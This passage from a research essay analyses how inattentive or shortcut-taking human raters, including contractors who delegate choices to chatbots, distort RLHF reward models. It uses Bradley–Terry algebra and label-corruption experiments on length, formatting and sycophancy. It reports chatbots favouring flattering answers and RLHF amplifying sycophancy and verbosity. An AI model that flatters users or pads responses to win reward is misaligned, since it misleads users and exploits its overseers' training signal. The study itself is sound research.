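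These judges had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Each could judge no more than three pairs per feature, had to explain every choice in writing, and knew that the researchers would reject careless submissions. The pay worked out at $15 an hour. A rater on the two-hundredth comparison of the week has none of these safeguards except perhaps the pay. (Written explanations don't guarantee careful reading either, since people sometimes defend choices they never made, as a choice-blindness experiment described later shows.)

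The evidence on length is therefore mixed. People tend to favour longer responses when the extra length may add content, and attentive people tend to reject longer responses when it doesn't. Inattentive people might not notice the difference and so use length as a shortcut, but none of these three studies compared attentive raters with inattentive ones.

### Confident tone

Readers can see a response's length at a glance, and a careful reader can check whether the extra words add anything. A confident statement is harder to check because the reader needs to know the subject or have time to look it up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether people more readily accept a response as correct when it sounds confident.

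"Human Feedback is not Gold Standard" examined what an overall quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers marked whether responses contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance or false statements. Another group rated the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the source text lowered it much less.

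The researchers then told AI models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. New groups of crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, looked for errors in the answers and rated their quality. Because the instructions might change how many errors the models made, the researchers themselves also checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

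Crowdworkers missed many factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers reported more. A developer relying on the crowdworkers' marks would have wrongly concluded that the cautious responses were less accurate.

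This is the clearest experimental evidence that people who judge AI responses rely on a cue in the response instead of making the judgement they were asked to make. It is limited because the researchers supplied the correct answers themselves and accept that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. They also had raters mark errors and rate responses rather than choose between two responses. More assertive responses received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that good responses may also seem more assertive.

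Some pairs included a response to a completely different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But like the sailboat test described earlier, this check would not catch people who skimmed.

Crowdworkers also marked the mismatched responses as containing more factual errors, although the instructions asked whether statements were true regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people formed an overall impression first and let it influence their answer to each specific question. This resembles attribute substitution, which doesn't require laziness, since even a conscientious rater with no time to look things up has little to go on except how a response sounds.

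The evidence that technical language sways raters is mixed. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between the complexity of a response and its quality rating, so raters might have taken long words as a sign of expertise. But when people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment compared a version with jargon to a plain version of the same answer, they preferred the one with jargon in only about a fifth of pairs. Seeing the two side by side made it obvious that the jargon was unnecessary. Raters who compare independently written responses don't have a plain version of the same answer to check against.

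### Lists and flattery

People followed formatting more clearly than any other cue Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. In about 90% of pairs, the majority of three people chose the list, though majority votes exaggerate how often individuals chose it. If each person independently chose the list 80% of the time, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time.

The experiment gives little reason to blame inattention. The instructions told people to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", so those who preferred a tidy layout were following them. The questions also came from real users of a chatbot website, and a list may be the most convenient answer to a question about, say, the health benefits of exercise. Preferring a list would be a shortcut if the rater took it as a sign of accuracy or thoroughness without checking either.

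In PRISM, each standard deviation increase in lists and headings was associated with a score 1.93 points higher, about a third of the increase associated with length. People also rated their chosen answer as more helpful and more creative when it had more lists and headings than the others, though these associations were small. Lists may make an answer easier to use, but it is less clear how they would make it more creative. The link with creativity looks more like a general good impression spreading to unrelated qualities, as Hosking and colleagues suspected happened with ratings of factual errors.

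The same preference appears in the data that trained the reward models. When one response was a list and the other was not, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. The paired responses could also differ in content, and models may use lists more often when a response contains several useful points.

Flattery had no clear effect on people's choices in a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. They wrote questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and paired a neutral answer with one that agreed more warmly. People chose the warmer answer about half the time. All three judges agreed on only about 22% of the pairs with a clear winner, so the even split did not come from everyone liking some kinds of flattery and disliking others. Commercial chatbots judging the same pairs chose the warmer answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

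Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that tired or distressed raters might react differently. People also react differently to praise of their own opinions than to praise of a stranger's, and the judges in this experiment had not written the questions. The result is therefore better evidence about paid raters than about ordinary users who rate replies to their own questions.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

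A rater can save almost all the effort by pasting both responses into a chatbot and asking which is better. Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, revealed in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that people read ChatGPT users' conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. A week later, in September 2026, his article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) reported that companies supplying such contractors had fired several of them for using AI.

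The second report draws on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

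These accounts establish that some contractors delegate their work, but not how many do. Contractors also write critiques and other text, so the accounts don't establish that anyone delegated the choice between two responses. Delegated choices would be harder to detect than delegated writing. According to Cox, the people who review contractors' work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast completion. A contractor who only clicks on A or B leaves no wording to examine, so only the speed might look suspicious, and the contractor can avoid that by waiting before clicking.

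Choices that raters delegate to a chatbot are also likely to look reliable. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatic methods for producing preference data, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, while different AI models agreed with one another on more than 90%. A project manager who ranked raters by agreement might therefore rank those who had used a chatbot highest. However, the AI models agreed with the human annotators about 80% of the time or more, so a chatbot may well choose better than a rater who would otherwise have guessed.

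Chatbots' preferences can differ from people's. Suppose people are evenly split between a flattering response and a neutral one, as they were in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, and a chatbot picks the flattering one 80% of the time. If raters secretly delegate a tenth of their choices to the chatbot, the flattering response's share rises from 50% to 53%. Developers who openly use AI judges can measure this tendency and correct for it, but this is difficult when the records list every choice as human.

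Delegation is the only shortcut in this section that certainly replaces the rater's own judgement. Raters may delegate for reasons other than inattention in the usual sense. The contractor with the termination letter described needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work, which sounds more like Krosnick's condition of low motivation.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or tried to sabotage the training by choosing the worst response. Choosing at random makes this person a guessing rater. Choosing the worst response is systematic, but it isn't a shortcut, because it takes as much reading as choosing the best. One person's account can't show how common either habit is, but it does confirm that raters who stop trying don't always follow a rule.

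### Is inattention the cause?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether inattention makes raters of AI responses rely more on response cues. Such an experiment could give some raters less time, a longer session or more distractions than others, and measure whether they follow a cue more often. The link is therefore unproven, although survey research makes it plausible.

A few related studies offer indirect evidence. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw two documents and picked the one they thought a human had written. They often put in little effort, choosing without expanding either document to read more in 76.3% of cases. The fastest quarter of choices, all made in under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the study's two groups of writers, while slower choices favoured one group.

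Hurried judges could have produced this even split by guessing, or by always picking the document on the left or the one with shorter sentences, if that cue was unrelated to the writer's group. Judges also set their own pace, so the fast and slow choices may have come from different kinds of people or documents. The study found no drift within a session. Judges picked the writer from the control group in 45.9% of early pairs, 45.7% of middle ones and 46.0% of late ones.

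*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of AI output and tested how well people solved reasoning problems when the output was sometimes wrong. Longer outputs also took longer to read, so its authors say they cannot tell whether the results came from the amount of information, reading time, fatigue or fading attention.

People report that time pressure makes them check less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants had about twenty minutes to work with an AI tool that answers questions about research papers, and one said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Everyone had roughly the same time limit, so the study could not test whether people with more time would rely on the AI less. Relying on an AI tool's answer also differs from choosing between two answers, but a rater who accepts claims for lack of time to check them could favour the more confident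 response.

JudgmentBench has some of the data needed for a better test, because Yang and colleagues recorded how long each judgement took and also switched which document was longer. Comparing pairs beat the marking scheme by a similar margin whether lawyers worked quickly or slowly, which gives no sign that the quick ones were worse judges. But this result comes from the original pairs, where the longer document was nearly always the right choice, so a hurried lawyer who looked only at length would have scored well. That lawyer would have gone wrong only on the switched pairs, and Yang and colleagues report those results by level of quality, not by the time each lawyer took.

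## How a shortcut becomes a large reward margin

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how the reward would change if some raters fell back on a cue. The examples below mix the three hypothetical raters from the beginning: a careful rater who is right 75% of the time, a guessing rater, and a length rater who picks the longer response 98% of the time. The proportions are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

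### Scoring each rater separately

A developer who fitted a separate reward to each rater and added the rewards together would give the length rater the most influence. When the better response is shorter, a careful rater contributes a margin of 1.10 in its favour, a guessing rater contributes nothing, and a length rater contributes 3.89 against it. It therefore takes four careful raters to outweigh one length rater.

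A serious argument for combining raters this way is that a user who cares a great deal should count for more than one who barely minds. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, want this because they aim to rank AI models by how much users value them on average. Pooling everyone's choices loses how strongly each user feels, and the two methods can favour different models. With three careful raters and one length rater, the summed margin on the pair above is about −0.6, which favours the worse response, but the better response wins 56.75% of the pooled choices, a margin of +0.27.

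Summing is the right method if consistency reflects strength of preference, because the fourth rater would then have the most at stake. But here the fourth rater is the only one who hasn't read the responses, and summing still gives that rater the most influence.

A length rater who never departed from the shortcut would have infinite log-odds, so no number of careful raters could outweigh that rater. Aiyer and Shao avoid infinite scores by replacing the log-odds of w wins in d comparisons with H(w) − H(d − w), where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) is 0. Five wins out of five then count as 2.28. If each rater judged the pair five times, the length rater's score would average 2.17 and a careful rater's 1.01, so three careful raters would be enough to outweigh the length rater. With more repeats, the averages would rise towards the raters' log-odds of 3.89 and 1.10.

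Few projects could use such a method, because it needs the same person to judge the same pair several times. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Developers of reward models usually pool different people's choices instead.

### Pooling everyone's choices

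Pooling limits what one rater can do, because each choice counts once, however consistent the person who made it. If a fraction f of the choices come from a second kind of rater, the better response wins a share

p = (1 − f) × p_careful + f × p_other

and its margin is ln(p / (1 − p)). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same mixture for raters under strain. The formula does not depend on whether 40% of raters always use a shortcut or every rater uses it for 40% of their choices.

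The table below combines 60% careful choices with 40% of another kind.

| Choices | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 75% (margin 1.10) | 75% (margin 1.10) |
| 40% guessing | 65% (margin 0.62) | 65% (margin 0.62) |
| 40% by length | 84.2% (margin 1.67) | 45.8% (margin −0.17) |

Guessing shrinks the reward margin between the two responses but leaves the better one ahead. Choosing by length increases the margin by half when the better response is longer, but puts the worse response ahead when the better one is shorter. This reversal happens once raters who choose by length make just over 34% of the choices.

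As with the tired rater described earlier, accuracy alone would not distinguish the two mixtures. If the better response is longer in half the pairs, it wins 65% of all choices in both mixtures.

The fitted reward matches none of the raters. A margin of −0.17 would suit someone who slightly prefers the worse response, but the careful raters clearly prefer the better one and the length raters strongly favour the longer one. *PEBS* makes the same point about pooled reward models in general, which fit an average rater who matches no individual. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this average rater a "mythical user". They also prove that if each user provides only one comparison, no method of combining the choices can always find the response with the highest average value, even with unlimited users. Their users all have genuine preferences, so careful reading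 alone would not remove the problem.

With more than two responses, pooling behaves like an old voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning combines raters who differ in unrecorded ways by Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against the others. Suppose there are four responses to a prompt: a good long one, a good short one, a poor long one and a poor short one. If raters are equally likely to see each pair, and both kinds of rater split evenly when their criterion doesn't separate the responses, the mixture with length raters produces these results:

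- the good long response wins 73% of its comparisons
- the poor long response wins 53%
- the good short response wins 47%
- the poor short response wins 27%

So although most of the choices are careful, the poor long response outranks the good short one.

### How much of the reward goes to length

A reward model reads the responses, so it can learn to score long and short ones differently. Suppose it gives a response a points for being the better of the two and b points for being the longer. To match the pooled choices, the points must satisfy

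a + b = 1.67

a − b = −0.17

which gives a = 0.75 and b = 0.92. Careful raters alone would give a = 1.10 and b = 0, and the mixture with guessing raters gives a = 0.62 and b = 0.

Both kinds of inattention therefore reduce the weight on quality, guessing slightly more than the shortcut. Only the shortcut adds weight to length, enough to exceed the weight on quality. More than half of the resulting 1.67 margin comes from length. Although this margin is larger than the careful raters' 1.10, it does not mean that the reward model puts more weight on quality.

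The average margin can hide this. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, the margin in favour of the better response averages 1.12, slightly higher than with careful raters alone. A developer who looked only at this average would miss that the reward model prefers the worse response in the other 30% of pairs.

The size of a margin matters because the next stage of training uses it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula for an idealised version of that stage, in which the language model maximises its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, an extra reward of m multiplies the odds of writing one response instead of another by exp(m / λ). When a padded version of a response is no better than the original, careful raters alone would give it no extra reward and the odds would stay the same, but with the mixture above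 and λ = 0.5, padding adds 0.92 to the reward and multiplies the odds by exp(1.84), or about 6.3.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a bias that raters share enters the reward. They study responses that agree with a user's false belief, but the algebra also works for length. It uses the log-odds that raters choose a long response over a short one to the same prompt, averaged over all such pairs. If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, long responses have a higher average reward than short ones exactly when this average is positive. In the mixture with length raters, where the longer response is better in half the pairs, the average is 0.92, the same as b.

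Shapira and colleagues note that the average can be negative even when long responses win most of the time. Suppose a prompt has one short response and ten long ones. Nine of the long responses beat the short one in 60% of comparisons, and the tenth loses to it in 98%. Long responses win 54% of the comparisons overall. But each of the nine adds 0.41 to the total and the tenth subtracts 3.89, so the short response gets a slightly higher reward than the average long one. If the 98% came from raters following some other shortcut, such as rejecting any response that opens with an apology, that one pair would still outweigh the other nine.

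### When a shortcut inflates a margin

Subtracting the careful raters' share from the pooled share shows when a shortcut raises the margin:

p − p_careful = f × (p_shortcut − p_careful)

Here p_shortcut is how often the shortcut picks the better response on that pair. The margin grows only if p_shortcut is higher than p_careful. This requires that the cue point to the better response and that the raters who use it follow it more consistently than careful raters follow their own judgement.

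A pair that careful raters find easy can fail the second condition. The table uses the same 60–40 mixtures and varies how often careful raters pick the better response.

| Careful raters' accuracy | Careful only | With guessing | By length, better is longer | By length, better is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.95 | −0.67 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 1.67 | −0.17 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 2.62 | 0.19 |
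| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 4.25 | 0.41 |

On the easiest pair, such as one where the shorter response is gibberish, the margin falls from 4.60 to 4.25 even though the longer response is better. This happens because the length rater slips 2% of the time, while the careful rater makes a mistake 1% of the time. Guessing lowers the margin far more, to 1.35.

The shortcut has the opposite effect on the hardest pair. Careful raters are almost evenly split, which gives a margin of 0.20, but adding length raters raises the margin to 0.95 when the better response is longer. When the better response is shorter, length raters reverse the ranking if they make just over 9% of the choices.

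The table assumes the same share of shortcuts at every level of difficulty. Krosnick's theory predicts that people satisfice more when a task is hard, so the share could be higher on hard pairs. Suppose raters always judge the 90% pair carefully, but choose by length 80% of the time on the 75% pair. If the better response is longer in both pairs, the easier pair has a margin of 2.20 and the harder one 2.65. A developer who read these margins as strength of preference would conclude that people felt more strongly about the pair they found harder to judge.

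Some developers have allowed for inattention, but only as guessing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. In their reward model, they included a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one clip is far better.

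That kind of allowance works well if the assumption is true. A developer who knew that 40% of choices were guesses could fit the formula

expected share = 0.6 × σ(m) + 0.2

where m is the margin and σ is the logistic function. The observed share of 65% then gives σ(m) = 0.75 and a margin of 1.10, exactly what the careful raters alone would have produced.

If the 40% come from length raters instead, the same correction makes the problem worse, because it attributes disagreement to guessing and so treats any remaining agreement as evidence of an even stronger preference. Under the correction, no margin can push the expected share above 80%, but the better response wins 84.2% of the time when it is longer, so the best-fitting margin on those pairs is infinite. When the better response is shorter, the corrected margin moves from −0.17 to −0.28, further in the wrong direction.

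### When the better response is always longer

The developer could calculate a and b only because the better response was longer in some pairs and shorter in others. If the better response is always longer, only the first equation remains, a + b = 1.67. The 1.67 points could all go to quality, all to length, or be split between them, and every split predicts the same choices.

JudgmentBench, the study of lawyers, comes close to this. Only about 11 of its original 1,530 comparisons could help separate the two explanations, and a percentage based on 11 choices has a standard error of about 15 points. Yang and colleagues therefore needed the follow-up with lengthened documents.

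Something other than the raters' choices then has to decide how the points are split between quality and length. Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, such as a multiple of a² + b². Among weights that satisfy a + b = 1.67, the penalty is smallest when the points are divided equally, with 0.84 for each. But this split depends on the units used for length. If the developer records each difference in length as 2 instead of 1, the same choices give the condition a + 2b = 1.67, and the penalty is smallest when quality gets 0.33 points and the difference in length gets 1.34.

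Including pairs in which the better response is shorter solves the problem only if the developer knows which response is better, and the developer is usually collecting choices to find that out. The second column of this table shows the scores that the weights calculated above, 0.75 for quality and 0.92 for length, give to four kinds of response. The last two columns show two explanations of those scores.

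| Response | Score | Quality, if length is worth 0.92 | Quality, if length is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 1.67 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Poor and long | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Good and short | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Poor and short | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who doesn't already know which responses are good sees only the scores. Going by the scores in the last column, the "poor" long response is better than the "good" short one, and the length raters have no bias.

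Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They give each response its own unknown quality and add a weight for a visible feature, such as length. Lowering that weight by any amount and raising the quality of every response with the feature by the same amount changes none of the predicted choices. They studied AI judges, but the proof doesn't depend on who makes the choices.

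They also checked whether more comparisons would help. In 48 sets of judgements, they changed the weight on elaborate wording, refitted everything else and measured how much worse the model explained the data. The fit was no worse in any set, including those with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, so more comparisons did not help determine the weight. But the data can reveal a preference for the response shown first, because the same two responses can appear in either order.

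Xu and colleagues could estimate the weight once they included a plain and an elaborate version of the same answer and required both to have the same quality. In a comparison between the two, quality cancels out and only the wording differs.

Ranking whole AI models is easier than ranking single responses, because each model's responses vary in length and formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French website for comparing chatbots. This variation lets it estimate a Bradley–Terry score for each model along with separate terms for differences in features such as length and formatting. But a model's longer responses may also contain more useful information, so the length term could include some quality. The paper therefore warns against treating the adjusted scores as measures of skill alone.

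### When length predicts every choice

The length rater's margin is finite, at 3.89, only because the rater occasionally misclicks. If the longer response won every comparison, the loss for each pair at margin b would be ln(1 + exp(−b)), which is 0.02 at b = 3.89 and 0.00005 at b = 10. A larger weight on length would always fit the choices better, so no weight would be best.

Statisticians call this complete separation. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* distinguishes it from a weaker case, quasi-complete separation, in which the scores tie on some pairs and predict all the others correctly. If raters always chose the longer response when the lengths differed and split evenly when the lengths were equal, the best-fitting weight on length would still be infinite. A single win for a shorter response makes it finite. With one such win in 1,000 pairs of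 unequal length, the weight is ln(999), or 6.91.

The same thing can happen to the scores of individual responses, as the single choice at the beginning showed. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The best-fitting difference in strength is infinite, although five games don't justify such certainty. With more players, the scores are finite only if every group of players has at least one win and one loss against players outside the group. If long responses never lose to short ones, they form a group that breaks this condition.

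Regularisation makes the difference finite by adding a penalty or some artificial data to discourage extreme values. One of Glickman's methods gives each player in a pair a small number δ of extra wins over the other. The developer can choose δ by deciding how likely a player should be to win again after a single victory. Suppose five raters see the same pair and all pick the longer response.

| Chance of winning again after one win | δ | Margin after five wins out of five |
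|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.40 |
| 90% | 0.125 | 3.71 |
| 99% | 0.0102 | 6.20 |

The five choices are the same in every row. They favour the longer response, but the developer's setting determines how large its reward margin is. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. That is a sensible way to limit overfitting, but held-out choices by the same raters, who choose by length, would support the weight on length.

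Without a penalty, the margin depends on when training stops. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes many small corrections to a model's weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a weighted sum of features can predict every label, the weights keep growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If length is the only feature, each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to the margin. The growth is slow because the corrections shrink as the fit improves. The proof mainly covers simple linear models, so it is only a rough guide to a reward model built from a large neural network.

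Length is unlikely to predict every choice in a large dataset, because raters often disagree and even a single careful rater will sometimes prefer the shorter response. Separation is more plausible within a narrow category, such as a few dozen comparisons about one kind of legal question, if a reward model can learn a separate rule for that category.

A large model can also separate the data without using length, by memorising which response won each pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* for DPO, which trains a language model directly on the pairs. If each response appears in only one pair and the model can adjust the probability of every response freely, the implied reward margin between each winner and loser grows without limit. DPO has a setting meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour,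 but in this case it only slows the growth.

If the reward model memorised the winner of each pair, its margins would be just as large even if all the raters had guessed, because every pair has a winner. Those margins would not carry over to new responses, but a weight on length applies to every response the language model later writes.

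## What reward models learn from careless labels

According to the Bradley–Terry formula, guessing shrinks reward margins, while a rule shared by raters adds weight to the cue it relies on. Real reward models are neural networks trained briefly on imperfect data, so they may not behave as the formula predicts. Wu tested this by deliberately corrupting the labels, which record which response won, and also tested how closely raters attend to their own choices.

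### Raters who defended choices they never made

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a research recruitment website. Each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic built from people's choices between chatbot responses. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants the response they had chosen on a new page and asked them to write why they chose it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

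People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so they missed 91%, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One of them had chosen a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

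| What the written reason referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The response on the page | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 (35.5%) |

The experiment is good evidence that people pay little attention to a choice once they have made it, but much weaker evidence about how they made it. Someone could read both responses closely, choose well and then trust the page to show their choice correctly. The 69 people-and-page combinations in the second row are consistent with this, because a person can describe the response they chose only if they have read some of it. The 71 vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from careless raters or from careful ones who dislike writing. Some people may also have noticed a swap and not reported it, since nine participants who never objected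 described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In ordinary projects nobody swaps the responses, and the dataset records the original click.

Wu also found that participants picked the same response as the dataset's original raters only 56.1% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each was right about 67% of the time. Two groups who mostly chose by length would have agreed far more often, so a widely shared rule seems unlikely on these pairs.

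### Random swaps shrink the margin

For the training experiment, Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 2 billion. The smaller model's average margin halved when an estimated 16.3% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at an estimated 32.6%. Random guessing matches the original label half the time, so these rates correspond to guessing on about a third and two-thirds of the pairs.

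Accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the model scored the human-preferred response higher, fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. It fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels are effectively random.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts most of this. When the better response wins 75% of comparisons, swapping 10% of the labels lowers its share to 70% and its margin from 1.10 to 0.85. It stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. But a model that fitted the shares exactly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of the labels were swapped, or sooner. The larger model's 32.6% must therefore partly reflect something else, such as its short training or the curve that Wu fitted to the results.

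A reward model's accuracy can stay almost the same while many of its individual rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs the other way round. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, because retraining on the same labels from a different random start also reverses some pairs that the model scores almost equally.

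*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience in a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. When a quarter of the labels were corrupted at random, the model scored about as well on two standard tests of reward models as one trained on the original labels. When all the labels were random, its scores fell to about chance. A uniform shift in the ratings also did little harm, so systematic errors are not always harmful. A length rule is different because its effect depends on a feature of the response that the reward model can detect.

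Wu also found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to close calls contributing most to learning, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Reversing a pair that splits 55 to 45 moves its margin from 0.20 to −0.20, whereas reversing one that splits 98 to 2 moves it from 3.89 to −3.89. The result appeared in both models, but it needs a better explanation before anyone concludes that careless choices matter most on close calls.

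### Noise can leave a reward for length

Wu found that the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels randomly swapped and 0.29 with 30%. The increase is unexpected because random swaps favour neither long nor short responses, so they should weaken a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher, along with everything else it learns from the labels.

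Wu's headline figure is a rise in the correlation between score and response length from 0.16 to 0.39 when half the labels are swapped, but this compares an ordinary correlation with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. The ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 at 50% swaps because the scores had bunched together. The rank correlation of 0.39 still means that a model trained on random labels tended to score longer responses higher.

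Labels chosen by coin toss contain no preference for length, so the reward model's preference must have come from the network or its training. Length may be an easy feature for a network to use when the labels contain little other information. If so, **guessing raters could produce a reward for length even if nobody chose by length**. That would be a second cause of the same distortion, and checking raters for shared rules would not reveal it. However, the evidence comes from one dataset and from models smaller than most used in products.

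Wu then tested the damaged reward models in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, chose among them with each damaged model, and scored the winners with the model trained on the original labels. Selection with the undamaged model improved the score by 0.335. With half of the labels swapped, selection did no better than picking at random.

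Each damaged model's own score for the winner nevertheless kept rising as N grew. This would happen even if the scores were random, because adding candidates can raise the maximum but never lower it. A developer who watched only that score would see what looked like steady progress. Wu's yardstick was also a reward model, trained on the original raters' choices, so it would count any shortcut those raters shared as an improvement.

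### Biased labels change what the model rewards

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that independent errors centred on the right answer average out as a dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. Min, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on labels with persistent shifts in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025). They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. If the shorter response originally won about half of the pairs, raters who chose by length 13% of the time would cause about as many flips. In a separate experiment, the researchers flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour more sycophantic responses, which flattered or agreed with the user.

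| Preferred responses in the test pairs | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 58.5% | 49.9% |
| Verbose | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| Less sycophantic | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| More sycophantic | 74.0% | 74.0% |

After the length flips, the model did no better than chance on pairs with a concise winner, but slightly better than before on pairs with a verbose winner. An average over both kinds of pair would hide part of this change. The result for sycophancy is less certain, because the less sycophantic set had only 171 pairs and the drop was 12 pairs.

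Min and colleagues' length-based flips lowered performance by 8.6 points on pairs where the concise response wins, while Wu's 10% random swaps lowered it by 0.9 points overall. The contrast fits the theory but exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error, because Min and colleagues tested the pairs that a length rule gets wrong. A fairer experiment would train one copy of a model on random flips and another on the same number of length-based flips, then test both on the same pairs.

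Allowing for more errors on difficult pairs would not capture a rule of choosing the longer response either. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate chance of error for each pair, based partly on the average length of the two responses and the difference between their lengths. Both numbers are the same whichever response wins, so the method can represent a rater who makes more mistakes on long responses, but not one who favours the longer response.

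Reward models can also rely on cues when nobody has tampered with the labels. In the experiment described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models across five features, including length and vagueness. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. The training data was only mildly imbalanced for some features. For example, when only one response had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. As with length, training seems to have exaggerated a pattern in the data.

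More data may reduce the problem. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from a question-and-answer forum, using readers' votes as labels. The models became more neutral about style as the researchers scaled up training. They did not improve on tests of subjective preference, which the researchers attribute partly to the tests favoring style. The result suggests that scale may reduce exaggerated patterns, but training would still push a larger model to reward length if most raters chose by length.

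### From a biased reward to different behaviour

A language model trained on a biased reward can end up more biased than the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions for such amplification. They study agreement with false beliefs, but as before, length can take its place in the derivation.

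The idealised training described earlier, with its penalty of strength λ for changing the language model, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r / λ), where r is its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Let q be the share of long responses before training. Let M_long be the average of exp(r / λ) over the long responses, and M_short the average over the short ones. Then

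change in share = q(1 − q) × (M_long − M_short) / (q × M_long + (1 − q) × M_short)

Long responses become more common exactly when M_long is greater than M_short. In statistical terms, being long must have a positive covariance with exp(r / λ) among the responses that the model originally writes. When λ is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards is enough. With the earlier condition on raters' log-odds, the whole chain is

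average log-odds of choosing long over short > 0

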